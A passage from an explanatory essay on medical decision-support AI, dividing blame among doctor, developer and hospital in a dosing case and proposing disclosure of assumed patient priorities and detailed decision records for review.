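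Human review does sometimes work. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. But reviewing requests was their job, whereas a ward doctor has to review a dose alongside other work.

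A clinician should be blamed for not overriding the system's advice only if they had enough time to review it, could see what it depended on, and could reject it without penalty. The hospital can check all three conditions. For example, if doctors typically accept a recommended dose within five seconds, the hospital knows they aren't reviewing it and shares responsibility if it lets this continue.

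On this view, the doctor in the fall case is partly responsible, because asking one question would have taken seconds and the dose wasn't urgent. The developer's share is larger, because it hid an assumption that determined the dose. The hospital's share depends on what it knew. If its logs had shown for months that most preference fields were blank, it should bear at least as much blame as the doctor.

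### Telling patients whose priorities were used

Informed consent requires a doctor to explain the main risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives. About half of American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and most of the others by what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Neither test clearly requires a doctor to mention that software ranked the options. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does require providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to notice and explanation for certain stand-alone high-risk systems, but not for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

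There is a reasonable argument against requiring more disclosure. Doctors don't tell patients which textbook they used or which colleague they asked. Patients already receive more information than they can absorb, and "we used AI" may worry them without helping them decide.

But a textbook doesn't usually rank treatments by assumptions about what this patient wants. Those assumptions are the most useful thing to disclose, because the patient can correct them. The doctor in the fall case could have said, "The computer suggests the higher dose. It assumes that pain relief matters more to you than staying alert, because that's what doctors have chosen for other patients. Is that right for you?" Saying this takes about ten seconds and would probably have changed the dose, whereas a general notice about AI in the admission papers would not have.

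Doctors don't need to explain the weights for every recommendation, since doing so adds little when one treatment is best at every plausible weight. The system can test a range of weights and prompt a conversation only when the ranking of treatments changes within that range. In an emergency, the doctor may have to act first and explain to the patient or family afterwards. A patient who agrees to a treatment hasn't agreed to let a developer learn from that choice, so the hospital should explain that use of the data separately.

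### The decision record

Nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what the system recommended and why, and what the doctor saw. An ordinary medical record contains little beyond the dose. The table lists what the hospital and developer should keep for every recommendation.

| Record | Entry in the fall case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version number, with a stored copy of the model and its settings | Can anyone reproduce the recommendation? |
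| Inputs | Every value used, when staff measured it, and "preference: blank" | What did the system have to work with? |
| Feedback sources | The hospitals and dates of the overrides, and how the program classified them | Where did the default weight come from? |
| Weights | Relief 0.7, tolerability 0.3, source: default | Whose priorities decided the ranking? |
| Options shown | Both doses, their order, their scores and any warnings | What could the doctor see? |
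| Choice | The higher dose, who chose it and when, and any plan made beforehand | Did the advice change the treatment? |
| Reason | What the patient wanted, or that nobody asked | Did anyone review the advice? |

With these records, an investigator can run the stored version on the original inputs and confirm that it recommends the higher dose. The investigator can then change only the weight, from 0.7 to 0.3, to see whether entering the patient's priority would have changed the advice. A version number alone isn't enough, because the developer may have deleted the old model before the investigation.

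If doctors have to fill in the "reason" field every time, they will click whatever is quickest, and the field will be useless. The system could require a reason only when the doctor overrides the advice, when the preference is blank, or when the options are nearly tied. All the other entries can be automatic.

The feedback entries should identify batches of overrides by code, and hospitals should store the clinicians' names separately under restricted access. An investigator needs to know that the default came from doctors responding to individual patients' requests, but rarely needs to know which doctors. Hospitals should also keep these records much longer than the six months the AI Act requires for logs. American patients often have two years or more to bring a malpractice claim, so it is safest to keep the decision record as long as the medical record it belongs to.
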